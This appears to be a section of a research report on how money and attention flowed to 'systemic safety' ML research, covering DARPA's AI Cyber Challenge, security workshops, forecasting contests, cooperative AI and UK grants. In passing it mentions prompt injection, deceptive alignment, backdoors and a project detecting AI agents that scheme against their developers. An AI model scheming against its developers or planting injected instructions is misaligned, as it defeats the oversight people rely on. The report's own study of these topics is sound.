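Prizes were a small part of the money available for safety research. The US National Science Foundation ran *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and planned $20 million over two years in grants of up to $1.5 million each. In its call for proposals, the foundation asked for systems that are robust to extreme events, ways to monitor them and, in some cases, methods of interpreting a model's internal workings. It also mentioned systems that competently pursue unintended objectives, which is an alignment problem.

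The call had no equivalent of systemic safety. Every proposal had to state what safety meant for a particular system with ML components and provide ways to establish how safe that system was. The call ruled out proposals that applied existing ML methods without addressing properties such as robustness and uncertainty. A team building a forecasting tool for a ministry might have qualified by guaranteeing that the tool behaved safely, but improving the ministry's decisions would not have been enough.

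The call also excluded research on securing ML systems against adversaries. This ruled out work on protecting the models themselves, the part of cyberdefence most closely connected with ML safety. But it also ruled out much robustness research, including the work on attacks that had dominated the 2022 workshop, so the exclusion is not a sign of particular hostility to systemic safety.

The first awards followed the call closely. The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* describes eleven projects, none of them on cyberdefence or institutional forecasting. A University of Wisconsin-Madison team planned to detect unfamiliar data, a Princeton team to monitor robots and intervene when necessary, and a University of Virginia team to test driving software in rare but realistic scenarios. The project nearest to systemic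 safety, by Virginia Tech and Berkeley, was on electrical power systems and included cooperative decision-making, but its main purpose was to keep systems with ML components working safely during unexpected events.

These eleven grants were worth almost ten times as much as all five competitions in the 2022 table combined. The organisers had been waiting for Open Philanthropy's decision on Autocast. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme, eight times Autocast's announced prize fund.

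## How much of the work was done by other communities?

Systemic safety made up only a small share of the work at ML safety workshops, which could mean that few people did this research anywhere, or that others did it under different names. For cyberdefence, the second explanation is clearly right. When the 2021 agenda appeared, security researchers had been holding a workshop on AI for 13 years. One US government contest later offered 26 times as much prize money as the five ML safety competitions of 2022 combined. Other communities also worked on forecasting and cooperation, though with less money.

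### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2023 the US government launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The defence research agency DARPA ran it, with help from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The prize fund was almost $20 million at first, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023). It grew to $29.5 million, according to DARPA's *AIxCC*. DARPA awarded seven small companies $1 million each to build entries (DARPA, 2024), and later promised $2 million to each of the seven teams that reached the final. The top three finalists won a further $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

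In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the organisers' database, the teams' code and discussions with the people involved. Some of the researchers had worked on the winning entry or helped to run the contest, so they knew it well but were not neutral. The seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on open-source programs. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that a model could not recall the answers from its training data.

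A team earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch that removed it. It could also earn points by judging whether a bug report was correct and by matching reports, flaws and patches. Late submissions earned as little as half the points. The organisers then multiplied each challenge score by a factor that depended on *r*, the share of the team's submissions that were accurate:

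Multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

A team that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost none of its score, and one that was right half the time lost about 6 per cent. The organisers wanted to encourage experiments while discouraging spam. But volunteers who maintain a real project would lose far more than 6 per cent of their time if half the reports they checked were wrong.

In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. DARPA originally reported 70 planted flaws in the final, so some early accounts give lower success rates. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which the systems had patched 11, while Zhang and colleagues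 later counted 25, of which they had patched 12.

DARPA's best-known figure, an average cost of about $152 per task, understates the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task could be a triggering input, a patch, an assessment of a report or a set of matched findings. Several teams could also succeed at the same task. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. That is probably too high an estimate for a single system, because seven systems were searching the same programs. Neither figure includes the engineers' pay.

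Language models clearly helped the search for flaws. When Zhang and colleagues compared the contest systems with ordinary fuzzing, the systems found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing missed, often because a language model could identify the required input format or which recent change to examine.

Repair was less reliable. Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents and reviewed the patches by hand. One agent produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but 20 were wrong. The other produced 57 that passed, and 26 were wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting how many times it could run, which left the underlying mistake in place. The contest systems mostly did better, though two had accuracy rates below a third.

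DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the results, and the others followed. Zhang and colleagues warn that the systems were built for large cloud budgets, while small projects need tools that run cheaply on one machine. DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrate the technology into important real-world software.

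The contest closely matches two of the agenda's requests, to find flaws and to patch them. It also favoured defence by giving patches three times as many points as inputs that triggered flaws. However, none of the 24 programs in the final was an ML library. They included curl, which transfers data, and systemd, which manages services on Linux computers. Better security for such programs helps ML systems only indirectly.

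There is no sign that the agenda inspired the contest. Zhang and colleagues call the contest a "spiritual successor" to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, in which automated systems attacked one another's software and defended their own. They do not cite the agenda among their 70 references, and neither DARPA's programme page nor its announcement of the results mentions it. An organiser may still have read the agenda, but DARPA was pursuing automated cyberdefence years before 2021.

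### Security workshops

The main specialist workshop, AISec, began in October 2008, according to *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)*, a page in the dblp computer-science bibliography. It meets every year alongside a large security conference. Submissions rose from 20 in 2008 to 72 in 2024, when the organisers accepted 18, according to ACM's *AISec '24* (2024).

AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) lists 39 papers for the November 2026 workshop, with 15 under AI for security and privacy and 24 under the security and privacy of AI itself. By comparison, only three of the 133 posters at the 2022 ML Safety Workshop were clearly about systemic safety. One of the two award-winning AISec papers proposed using prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an AI system will read, to defend against attackers who use AI.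 Prompt injection exploits a weakness that robustness researchers try to remove.

Only some of the work at AISec would count as systemic safety. In 2024, 13 of the 18 papers were in sessions on privacy-preserving ML or the security of ML models. Judging by the abstracts, only two of the other five clearly used ML to build a defence, one against fake social-media accounts and one against networks of hijacked computers. Another tested ML intrusion detectors under attack. The remaining two described attacks, one of which recovered details of a model from the sound of the chip running it. The ML safety community is therefore not the only one that prefers to study attacks on models.

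AISec is also only part of the field. IEEE's *8th Deep Learning Security* (2025) belongs to another workshop series, which began in 2018 if it has met every year. ICML, a leading ML conference, has hosted a workshop called ML4Cyber, which a speaker at AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) helped to chair. The large security conferences also publish research on the subject, so workshop counts miss much of it.

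Nicholas Carlini, one of the agenda's co-authors, knew this community well, having co-edited the AISec proceedings in 2019 and again in 2021, the year the agenda appeared. This makes it odd that Hendrycks gave ML for cyberdefence the top rating for neglectedness in 2022. The rating is easier to defend if he meant neglect by researchers concerned with existential risk, or neglect of work on protecting powerful AI systems in particular.

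Ideas may since have moved from AI safety into security. AISec's 2026 topic list includes dangerous-capability tests, scalable oversight and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. These terms are common in AI safety and the list doesn't mention the agenda, so their inclusion isn't evidence that the agenda influenced AISec.

### Forecasting contests and reasoning tools

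Metaculus started its contests for AI systems in 2024 with four quarterly tournaments worth $30,000 each, according to *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Q3*. Metaculus (2026) now offers $50,000 a season and $1,000 every two weeks for short contests, or about $176,000 a year with three seasons. *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Spring 2026* gives a higher figure for that season, $58,000, probably because it includes eight of the short contests.

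At this rate, Metaculus would need about three and a half years to offer as much as the $625,000 that the ML safety community, through CAIS, announced for Autocast. But Autocast's main round probably never took place, while Metaculus has held its contests repeatedly. In spring 2026, 173 AI systems entered the Metaculus contest, 111 of them from outside Metaculus. The rules forbid human help during the contest and require every system to explain its reasoning for each forecast, though prizes are awarded for accuracy.

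For a short time, much larger grants for this kind of work seemed likely. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) planned in its *Request for Proposals* to spend $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. The call covered AI forecasters, tools that break a vague question into measurable ones, and tools that write scenarios for planning. It focused mainly on high-stakes decisions, especially about global catastrophic risks. This is very close to what Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed for political leaders.

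Applications closed on 6 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. The original $8–10 million is therefore a poor estimate of what researchers will receive.

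The call doesn't mention the 2021 agenda. Its examples of earlier work on AI forecasters include research from 2023 and 2024 and the Metaculus contests, and it names several forecasting benchmarks but not Autocast. Omitting Autocast is more significant than omitting the agenda, because Autocast was the agenda's most direct attempt to start research on AI forecasting.

Smaller programmes support tools for human judgement more broadly. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit, ran a 12-week fellowship on AI tools for coordination and epistemics, meaning how people form accurate beliefs. In *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the foundation offered each participant $25,000 to $50,000 and suggested that such work could be decisive in averting existential risk. The Cosmos Institute and the free-speech organisation FIRE have $1 million in cash and computing credit for projects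 that help people seek the truth. Their awards are typically $1,000 to $10,000, enough for a 90-day prototype but not for a trial in a government department.

### Cooperative AI

Research on cooperative AI already had its own funding when the agenda appeared. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced its launch in May 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The foundation now names Macroscopic Ventures as the source, apparently the same funder under a new name. According to GovAI, the foundation grew out of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper co-written by Allan Dafoe. Researchers had also held a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS 2020.

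Systemic safety did not formally include cooperation until 2022, so if one programme influenced the other, the foundation or the research behind it probably influenced the agenda.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. The foundation's original funder gave the laboratory another $3 million. The laboratory studies game theory for autonomous AI agents to make them cooperate, so it is mainly trying to improve the agents themselves. The foundation later gave $213,707 to a Harvard project on AI for negotiation in humanitarian crises, which is closer to the agenda's original idea of helping people make decisions under pressure.

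The foundation also has to deal with dual use, since the ability to make binding promises can help an agent keep a useful agreement or make a threat more credible. It tries to support abilities that help cooperation more than they help deception or coercion. This approach resembles the agenda's preference for "clearly defensive" security tools and is similarly hard to apply when one ability serves both purposes.

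### The UK's systemic safety grants

The UK government's Systemic Safety Grants have the most similar name. Its AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced them at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. The programme started with £4 million and was due to grow to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. More than 300 teams applied, and 20 won grants of up to £200,000 each, according to the institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

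The projects include teaching trade-union members about AI risks, investigating accidents and overseeing language models in hospitals. Many concern how institutions should handle AI, so they fall outside the 2021 category. By this report's own count, based on the titles, no project is plainly about ML for cyberdefence or political forecasting. One project, on AI agents that check whether information is true, is a reasonable match for improved epistemics. Two more might qualify, one on an AI guide for investors and one on AI in judges' decisions.

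Three further titles are about cooperation among AI agents, so the total is between one and six of the 20 projects, depending on the definition. A project on confidential computing for AI models is a borderline case. It would protect models and data, as Hendrycks and colleagues wanted, but its title doesn't suggest that it uses ML to do so.

The UK AI Safety Institute's reasoning resembles the agenda's. In *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, the institute argued that AI's risks depend on the surrounding systems and infrastructure as well as on the models. But this idea is common in safety engineering, and the announcement of the awards doesn't mention the agenda.

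The institute has spent far more on alignment than on systemic safety. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports an average of £450,000 for each alignment project, more than double the maximum systemic grant. More than 800 teams applied for the alignment money, and about 7 per cent succeeded. The success rate was about the same in the systemic programme, so its smaller budget did not reflect a lack of applicants.

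Some funders spread their money across several areas. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for 11 projects, following calls for proposals that included cybersecurity and biosecurity. Caltech's project, which uses AI to detect biological threats, fits the broader version of systemic safety in Hendrycks's textbook. But Apollo Research's project, on detecting AI agents that scheme against their developers, belongs under monitoring, so only part of the total counts as funding for systemic safety.

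### Comparing the money

The table compares these programmes with the agenda's own prizes. Adding the rows together would be misleading, because some are announcements, some are awards, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's money may last for many years.

| Programme | Kind of money | Sum | Relation to systemic safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ML safety competitions, 2022 | Prizes | $1.125 million announced | $625,000 for forecasting, mostly never guaranteed |
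| SafeBench, 2025 | Prizes | $250,000 | $90,000 on a generous reading |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | Prizes | $29.5 million | Cyberdefence |
| First Metaculus series | Prizes | $120,000 | Forecasting |
| Coefficient Giving's call | Grants | $8–10 million planned, then reduced | Forecasting and reasoning |
| Cosmos Institute's pool | Grants and computing credit | $1 million | Reasoning tools |
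| Cooperative AI Foundation | Commitment, partly for grants | $15 million | Cooperation |
| UK systemic safety grants | Grants | £4 million, due to reach £8.5 million | One to six of the first 20 projects |

Prize money also understates the work behind the AI Cyber Challenge. Forty-two teams competed for places in the final, and most built systems but did not reach it. The prize total also leaves out credit for the finalists to use language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which each donated $350,000 of it.

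Ordinary research budgets are even harder to compare. Universities and companies pay many of the people who write AISec papers, and their accounts rarely separate ML for cyberdefence from other security research. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to subsidised security tools is larger than everything in the table, but it is mostly a discount on a product. It helps organisations use ML for defence, and we can't infer from it how much anyone spent on inventing new methods.

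## Why did systemic safety attract less attention?

Most explanations for the small share of systemic safety papers are inferences. Hendrycks published his reasons for thinking some problems more important or more tractable than others, but we can't infer from them why other researchers chose their topics. The best available check is to compare each explanation's predictions with the record.

The gap in attention was fairly narrow. Only three of the 133 posters at the 2022 ML Safety Workshop were clearly about systemic safety, but forecasting had the largest prize announced that year, and security researchers were doing plenty of related work elsewhere. Cyberdefence and forecasting may also have received less attention for different reasons, so an explanation for one may not apply to the other.

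### The 2022 ratings

In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks scored research problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove. Neglectedness is how little researchers have explored a problem, so a three means hardly anyone works on it. Tractability is how much progress extra resources would probably bring. Hendrycks and Mazeika published a similar table, called its scores rough estimates, and advised researchers to weigh the product of the three factors. The table below gives the scores from Hendrycks's post. Its last column, calculated for this report, is their product.

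| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Monitoring | Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Monitoring | Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Monitoring | Backdoors | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Alignment | Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Alignment | Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
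| Alignment | Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Alignment | Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Systemic safety | ML for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Systemic safety | ML for improving epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Systemic safety | Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Only three of the twelve problems scored below 3 for importance, and two of those were systemic safety's original topics. Hendrycks thought better epistemics could help people develop and deploy AI, but "would not solve any fundamental problems in AI safety on its own". People who wanted to reduce existential risk as directly as possible therefore had a reason to work on alignment instead, for example on power-averseness, which means building models that avoid gaining more power than they need.

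Overall, though, the ratings do not support giving systemic safety less attention. When each problem's ratings are multiplied, cyberdefence ties with three alignment problems for the highest score, and it is the only problem rated three for tractability. Neglectedness partly describes low attention, so it cannot explain why attention was low. Without that factor, cyberdefence scores six, tied with adversarial robustness and honest AI for the highest score. Researchers who followed the ratings would have been at least as willing to work on cyberdefence as on adversarial robustness.

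Researchers evidently did not follow the scores closely, since robustness dominated the workshop despite its low score for neglectedness. Hendrycks and Mazeika had warned that the framework suits individual researchers, not whole communities or grantmakers, because if everybody abandoned the crowded problems, those problems would become neglected.

All four alignment problems also scored three, at the neglected end of the scale, and Hendrycks wrote that nobody was working on automated moral philosophy. But he expected honest AI to become less neglected soon because it was "a very easy sell to the ML community". He wrote that few people cared about superforecasting, let alone ML for it. These comments are one person's impressions, but they are useful evidence about demand because he was trying to recruit researchers.

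Some of the neglectedness scores are debatable. A reader's comment on the post pointed out that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020. Much of that work may have little to do with making AI systems cooperate safely, so the score depends on which papers are counted. The justification for the cyberdefence score is stranger, because it cites security researchers' shortage of computing power rather than a shortage of researchers.

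The agenda's authors also promoted systemic safety less in some of their own writing. Hendrycks's public preview left it out. When Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in their risk questionnaire for five example papers, they chose work on adversarial training, moral behaviour in text games, anomaly detection, backdoors and power-seeking, but nothing on systemic safety. These omissions may have made the area look optional, but they probably had little effect, since the workshop's call for papers included it.

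### Robustness had a head start

Robustness researchers had far more to build on. Hendrycks noted in 2022 that one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection had somewhat more than 1,000. Hendrycks and colleagues could also cite several existing robustness benchmarks. A student could test a new defence on one of these and compare it with published results.

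According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, concrete goals and metrics drive nearly all progress in ML. This would explain why papers clustered around problems with established benchmarks. In 2019, two years before systemic safety was named as a research area, 40 per cent of the papers at the safety workshop were about adversarial examples.

Newcomers to forecasting had much less to work with. A dataset called ForecastQA appeared in 2021, but Zou and colleagues found that many of its questions were nonsensical or ambiguous, because the crowdworkers who wrote them had no forecasting experience. Their own benchmark, Autocast, came out in June 2022, less than six months before the workshop.

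The other half of improved epistemics, finding considerations that leaders have missed, is harder still to turn into a benchmark. Zou and colleagues thought it more valuable than forecasting. If most people implicitly give some danger a one-in-ten-million chance, while a few argue that the chance is closer to one in ten, drawing attention to that disagreement could be far more useful than improving a familiar forecast by a few percentage points. But a forecasting benchmark contains only questions that somebody has already thought to ask, so it leaves out the dangers that a tool for finding missed considerations should identify.

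Cyberdefence is the exception to this explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues cited SOREL-20M, a large 2020 benchmark for malware detection, and a 2021 review of ML methods for detecting network intrusions, so researchers could have found both data and earlier results through the agenda's reference list. The 2022 workshop still had only two posters on malware detectors.

The head start also better explains why robustness drew so much attention than why systemic safety drew so little. Alignment had few settled benchmarks, yet posters with titles on alignment outnumbered those clearly about systemic safety by about five to one.

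### Security researchers had somewhere else to go

People who built malware detectors could already publish at AISec or at the large security conferences, which may have kept them away from ML safety. The counts fit this explanation, since cyberdefence papers appeared at security workshops and few appeared at ML safety workshops.

Robustness papers filled the ML safety workshop in 2022, even though robustness researchers could also publish at security venues such as AISec, whose 2026 workshop accepted more papers on the security of AI itself than on using AI for security. A second venue is therefore not enough to keep a subject out of the ML safety workshop. The difference may be that adversarial examples had also become a standard topic at general ML conferences, while malware detection remained a specialist topic.

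Researchers' skills probably mattered too. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that a problem is more likely to be neglected if most researchers lack the skills for it. Someone who can train an image classifier can start work on adversarial images almost immediately, but needs to learn a lot about operating systems and attackers before building a useful intrusion detector.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that there was "very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity". Deep learning is only one part of ML, so this could be true alongside a large older literature on other ML methods for security. But the statement gave readers little idea of how many potential collaborators already worked in security.

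The agenda's advice to choose "clearly defensive" techniques is a less convincing explanation. The advice did discourage automated attacks on software, an active part of security research, and two of the 2025 SafeBench winners measured hacking ability. But it was not a condition of entry to the workshop, and it allowed intrusion detection, malware detection and software repair. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose scoring favoured defence, later drew 42 teams. If the advice had been the main obstacle, we would expect many defensive papers and few offensive ones, but there were hardly any plainly defensive papers either.

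### The capabilities-externality test

A capabilities externality arises when safety research also makes AI generally more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not think general capability was bad in itself. A more intelligent model may avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more harm if somebody misuses it or it pursues the wrong goal. They wanted safety researchers to improve safety more than ordinary progress in AI would have.

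To apply the test, researchers measure how much a method improves a safety goal, such as anomaly detection, and then how much it affects signs of general ability, such as accuracy on a standard image benchmark. A method improves the balance between the two if safety rises by more than the gain in general ability would predict. A stricter version of the test allows almost no gain in general ability. In one example, more accurate image classifiers tended to be better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improved detection without improving accuracy.

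To see how the test might apply to forecasting, suppose a system starts with a Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better) and gets 60 per cent on a test of general reasoning. Suppose also that, across existing models, each extra percentage point on the reasoning test normally goes with a Brier score 0.005 lower.

| Change to the system | Reasoning test | Brier score expected from the trend | Actual Brier score | Improvement beyond the trend |
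|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Better search for news | 60% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Larger general model | 70% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Training on past forecasting questions | 64% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Better news search passes both versions of the test. The larger model forecasts better than the original, but only by as much as its general ability would predict, so it fails. Training on past questions gives the best forecasts and improves the balance, but it fails the stricter version because it also improves the model's general reasoning.

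Forecasting is an awkward case because its purpose is accuracy. Hendrycks warned that the Brier score combines accuracy with calibration and tracks general ability much more closely than pure calibration measures do. He advised safety researchers against using it as their main measure of calibration. Organizers of forecasting contests can hardly follow this advice, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster may still be useless.

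Zou and colleagues applied the questionnaire version of the test to Autocast. They ticked the box for work that helps research towards goals such as general prediction, and called the link between forecasting and general capabilities "currently unclear". To defend the work, they argued that IQ only modestly predicts people's forecasting skill, especially at the extremes. But larger models tended to forecast better in their experiments, and evidence about people may not apply to machines.

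The paper that introduced the forecasting benchmark suggested that researchers concentrate on engineering forecasting systems rather than improving the underlying models. It said that safety researchers should stop working on the problem if this still produced externalities that were hard to avoid. Papers that introduce a benchmark don't usually include such a condition.

Later evidence gives some support to the engineering route. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which surveyed 39 developers after a tournament in autumn 2025, concluded that when everybody uses a leading model, the choice of scaffolding (the software around the model) makes a much larger difference. Software that finds and compares news articles for a forecast need not make the model itself more capable.

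Other researchers have taken the riskier route of training models to forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites "Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future" and "LLMs can teach themselves to better predict the future". Training a model to reason about world events could plausibly help it with other kinds of planning, though someone would have to measure that.

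The worry that forecasting research would also improve general ability probably did not keep many people away from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika did call the area "tentative" for this reason, but the researchers most concerned about such externalities also built Autocast, and a few months later CAIS, which Hendrycks directs, announced $625,000 in prizes for it. Most ML researchers did not share the concern, and a chance to improve general ability would have attracted many of them.

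Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that training models on users' preferences has predictable capabilities externalities, because users prefer smarter models. This kind of training still became one of the most widely used techniques in alignment. Concern about these externalities also cannot explain the shortage of cyberdefence papers, since Hendrycks described much of that work as engineering that does not affect the underlying models.

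### Models were too weak

Hendrycks described forecasting in 2022 as "fairly outside the capabilities of current models". The Autocast results support this: even the best models were far less accurate than the human crowd. Their confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Zou and colleagues found that one of the best models had a calibration error of 40 per cent on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, compared with 8 per cent for the crowd. A model trained on the crowd's past forecasts had an error of 17 per cent, still too high for a minister to rely on.

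Research on the subject has grown as models have improved, as we would expect if weak models had held it back. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* cites at least eleven works on forecasting with language models that came after Autocast. *LEAP* (2026) cites FutureX, a forecasting benchmark that appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading ML conference. Many of the researchers involved may never have thought of their work as systemic safety, so the growth would not show up in a count of ML safety papers.

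Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that safety researchers could leave general capabilities to the rest of the field and use them later for safety problems, which may have encouraged researchers to wait. They saw plenty to do in the meantime on most problems, but forecasting in 2022 depended on abilities that models did not yet have. A researcher who accepted the argument could reasonably have worked on something else until better models arrived.

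Poor performance does not usually deter ML researchers, though, and unsolved problems can attract people who believe the next idea will work. Hendrycks pointed out that no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple set of handwritten digits, yet robustness was the most popular area. Transparency, the effort to understand how models work inside, got the lowest score for tractability but had a large community and tens of millions of dollars from DARPA.

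Weak models may have held back work on cooperative AI, where Hendrycks found it especially difficult to do meaningful research on several agents making a series of decisions. They don't explain why cyberdefence attracted less attention, since he thought it might not need any new fundamental research.

### Institutions were hard to reach

The agenda proposed tools for political leaders and military command centres, but few ML researchers know the people who would use them. An academic can't easily watch a cabinet deal with a crisis, and a government may not want to reveal which forecasts it used. Showing that a tool improved decisions would have required this kind of access, which a student working on image classifiers didn't need.

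The tools also require careful use. Zou and colleagues warned that a leader might treat a 3 per cent chance as no chance, or put off a decision until a more reliable forecast arrived. Preventing a danger early often takes fewer resources than waiting for certainty. To find out whether officials make these mistakes, researchers would have to work with them for some time, which is slower than testing a model on a benchmark.

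These obstacles may help explain the lack of trials in real institutions, but they do not explain the lack of papers. Zou and colleagues built Autocast from public tournaments and news articles without asking any official to use it. Researchers could also have tested advisory tools on volunteers or in war games.

Institutions were at least partly open to forecasting. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021 that some forecasts for command centres were starting to use ML, and cited an exercise led by the US military's Northern Command. RAND, a policy research organisation, has held a student forecasting competition with Metaculus on 21 policy questions, including North Korean nuclear tests and the risk of coups in Africa. The competition is weak evidence of government demand for AI, because the forecasters were students and RAND is not a government department, but it shows that policy organisations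 will work with outside forecasters. Mantic has since supplied AI forecasts to the British government.

### Funding disappeared

FTX's collapse in November 2022 ended the competition for safety benchmarks, and Autocast's main round probably never took place. Systemic safety may therefore have lost its best chance to attract newcomers just as language models were becoming useful for forecasting.

Backdoor research suggests that a lasting competition might have drawn more attention to systemic safety. Hendrycks wrote in 2022 that people did not commonly associate backdoor research with safety, and saw an opportunity to change this. The Trojan Detection Challenge ran that year and returned in 2023, when more than 125 teams took part. Its first edition offered less than a tenth of the prize money announced for Autocast. The comparison is imperfect because the 2023 contest also included attacks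 on language models, which had become a very popular subject.

FTX collapsed too late to explain the gap at the 2022 workshop. Researchers presented their papers there on 9 December, about a month after the collapse, and had probably written most of them before it. The loss of the benchmark prize also cost the other three areas money.

Some funding for judgements about AI continued after the Future Fund's competition was abandoned. In 2023, Open Philanthropy paid $225,000 to six winners of its *AI Worldviews Contest*, described on its forum page as a "spiritual successor" to that competition. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners from 135 submissions, along with a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up of a human forecasting tournament. CAIS had hoped Open Philanthropy would support Autocast, and the funder evidently valued forecasts about AI, but these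 prizes rewarded essays and human forecasting rather than ML tools.

A forecasting contest could also keep running without $625,000. In one of the early quarterly contests in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, the five largest prizes totalled $24,787. The winner received $9,658, and $3,410 went to an entry called manticAI, presumably from the company that later worked for the British government. Organisers may help a field more by offering small prizes every few months than by announcing a large one that nobody can guarantee.

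The clearest financial obstacle in the record is a rule in the National Science Foundation's 2023 safety programme, which supported only work on the safety of particular systems with ML components. The rule came too late to affect the 2022 workshop, but it kept most systemic safety research out of one of the largest public programmes for ML safety.

### Policy turned to frontier models

In 2023 governments began to focus on testing the most advanced individual models. A US executive order in October required developers of very powerful models to report their safety test results, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the following month. This gave researchers who wanted to influence policy a new reason to build tests for dangerous abilities, work that the 2021 agenda had placed under monitoring.

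The SafeBench results fit this explanation quite well. The winners closest to systemic safety tested hacking or biological skills, and government institutes later used one of them, Cybench. Researchers would naturally build what those institutes were likely to use.

But the workshop papers of 2019 and 2022 came before this change in policy, so the change can only have prolonged an existing gap. Governments also gave systemic safety some support in this period, through the AI Cyber Challenge and the UK's grants. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House to invest in cybersecurity to protect their unreleased models, which was one of the agenda's original concerns. Attention to frontier models probably shifted work towards testing without reducing cyberdefence research overall.

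### Assessment

In the table, "documented" means written records show that the factor influenced where people worked or what funders would support, although the size of its effect is unknown. A "plausible" explanation fits much of the evidence, but so do others. A "weak" one has the wrong timing or conflicts with important evidence.

| Explanation | Assessment | What it explains best | Main reason for doubt |
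|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness had a large literature and benchmarks | Documented | The large share of robustness papers | Malware detection also had data and earlier research |
| Security researchers had their own venues | Documented | The shortage of cyberdefence papers | Robustness researchers could use the same venues |
| Grant rules required work on particular ML systems | Documented | Exclusion from a large programme in 2023 | The gap already existed in 2022 |
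| The benefits to safety looked indirect | Plausible | A preference for alignment | Cyberdefence had a joint top score overall |
| Models were too weak | Plausible | The late growth of forecasting research | Other very difficult problems were popular |
| Funding disappeared in 2022 | Plausible | The failure to build on Autocast | The 2022 papers mostly came first, and other areas lost money too |
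| Policy turned to frontier models | Plausible | The later move towards tests of dangerous abilities | It began after the gap, and governments also funded cyberdefence |
| Institutions were hard to reach | Weak | The lack of trials with real decision-makers | Researchers could write papers without access to officials |
| Forecasting might increase general capabilities | Weak | Caution among some safety researchers | The same community announced its largest 2022 prize for forecasting |
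| The agenda favoured purely defensive work | Weak | The absence of some attack research | Few people submitted the defensive work it allowed |
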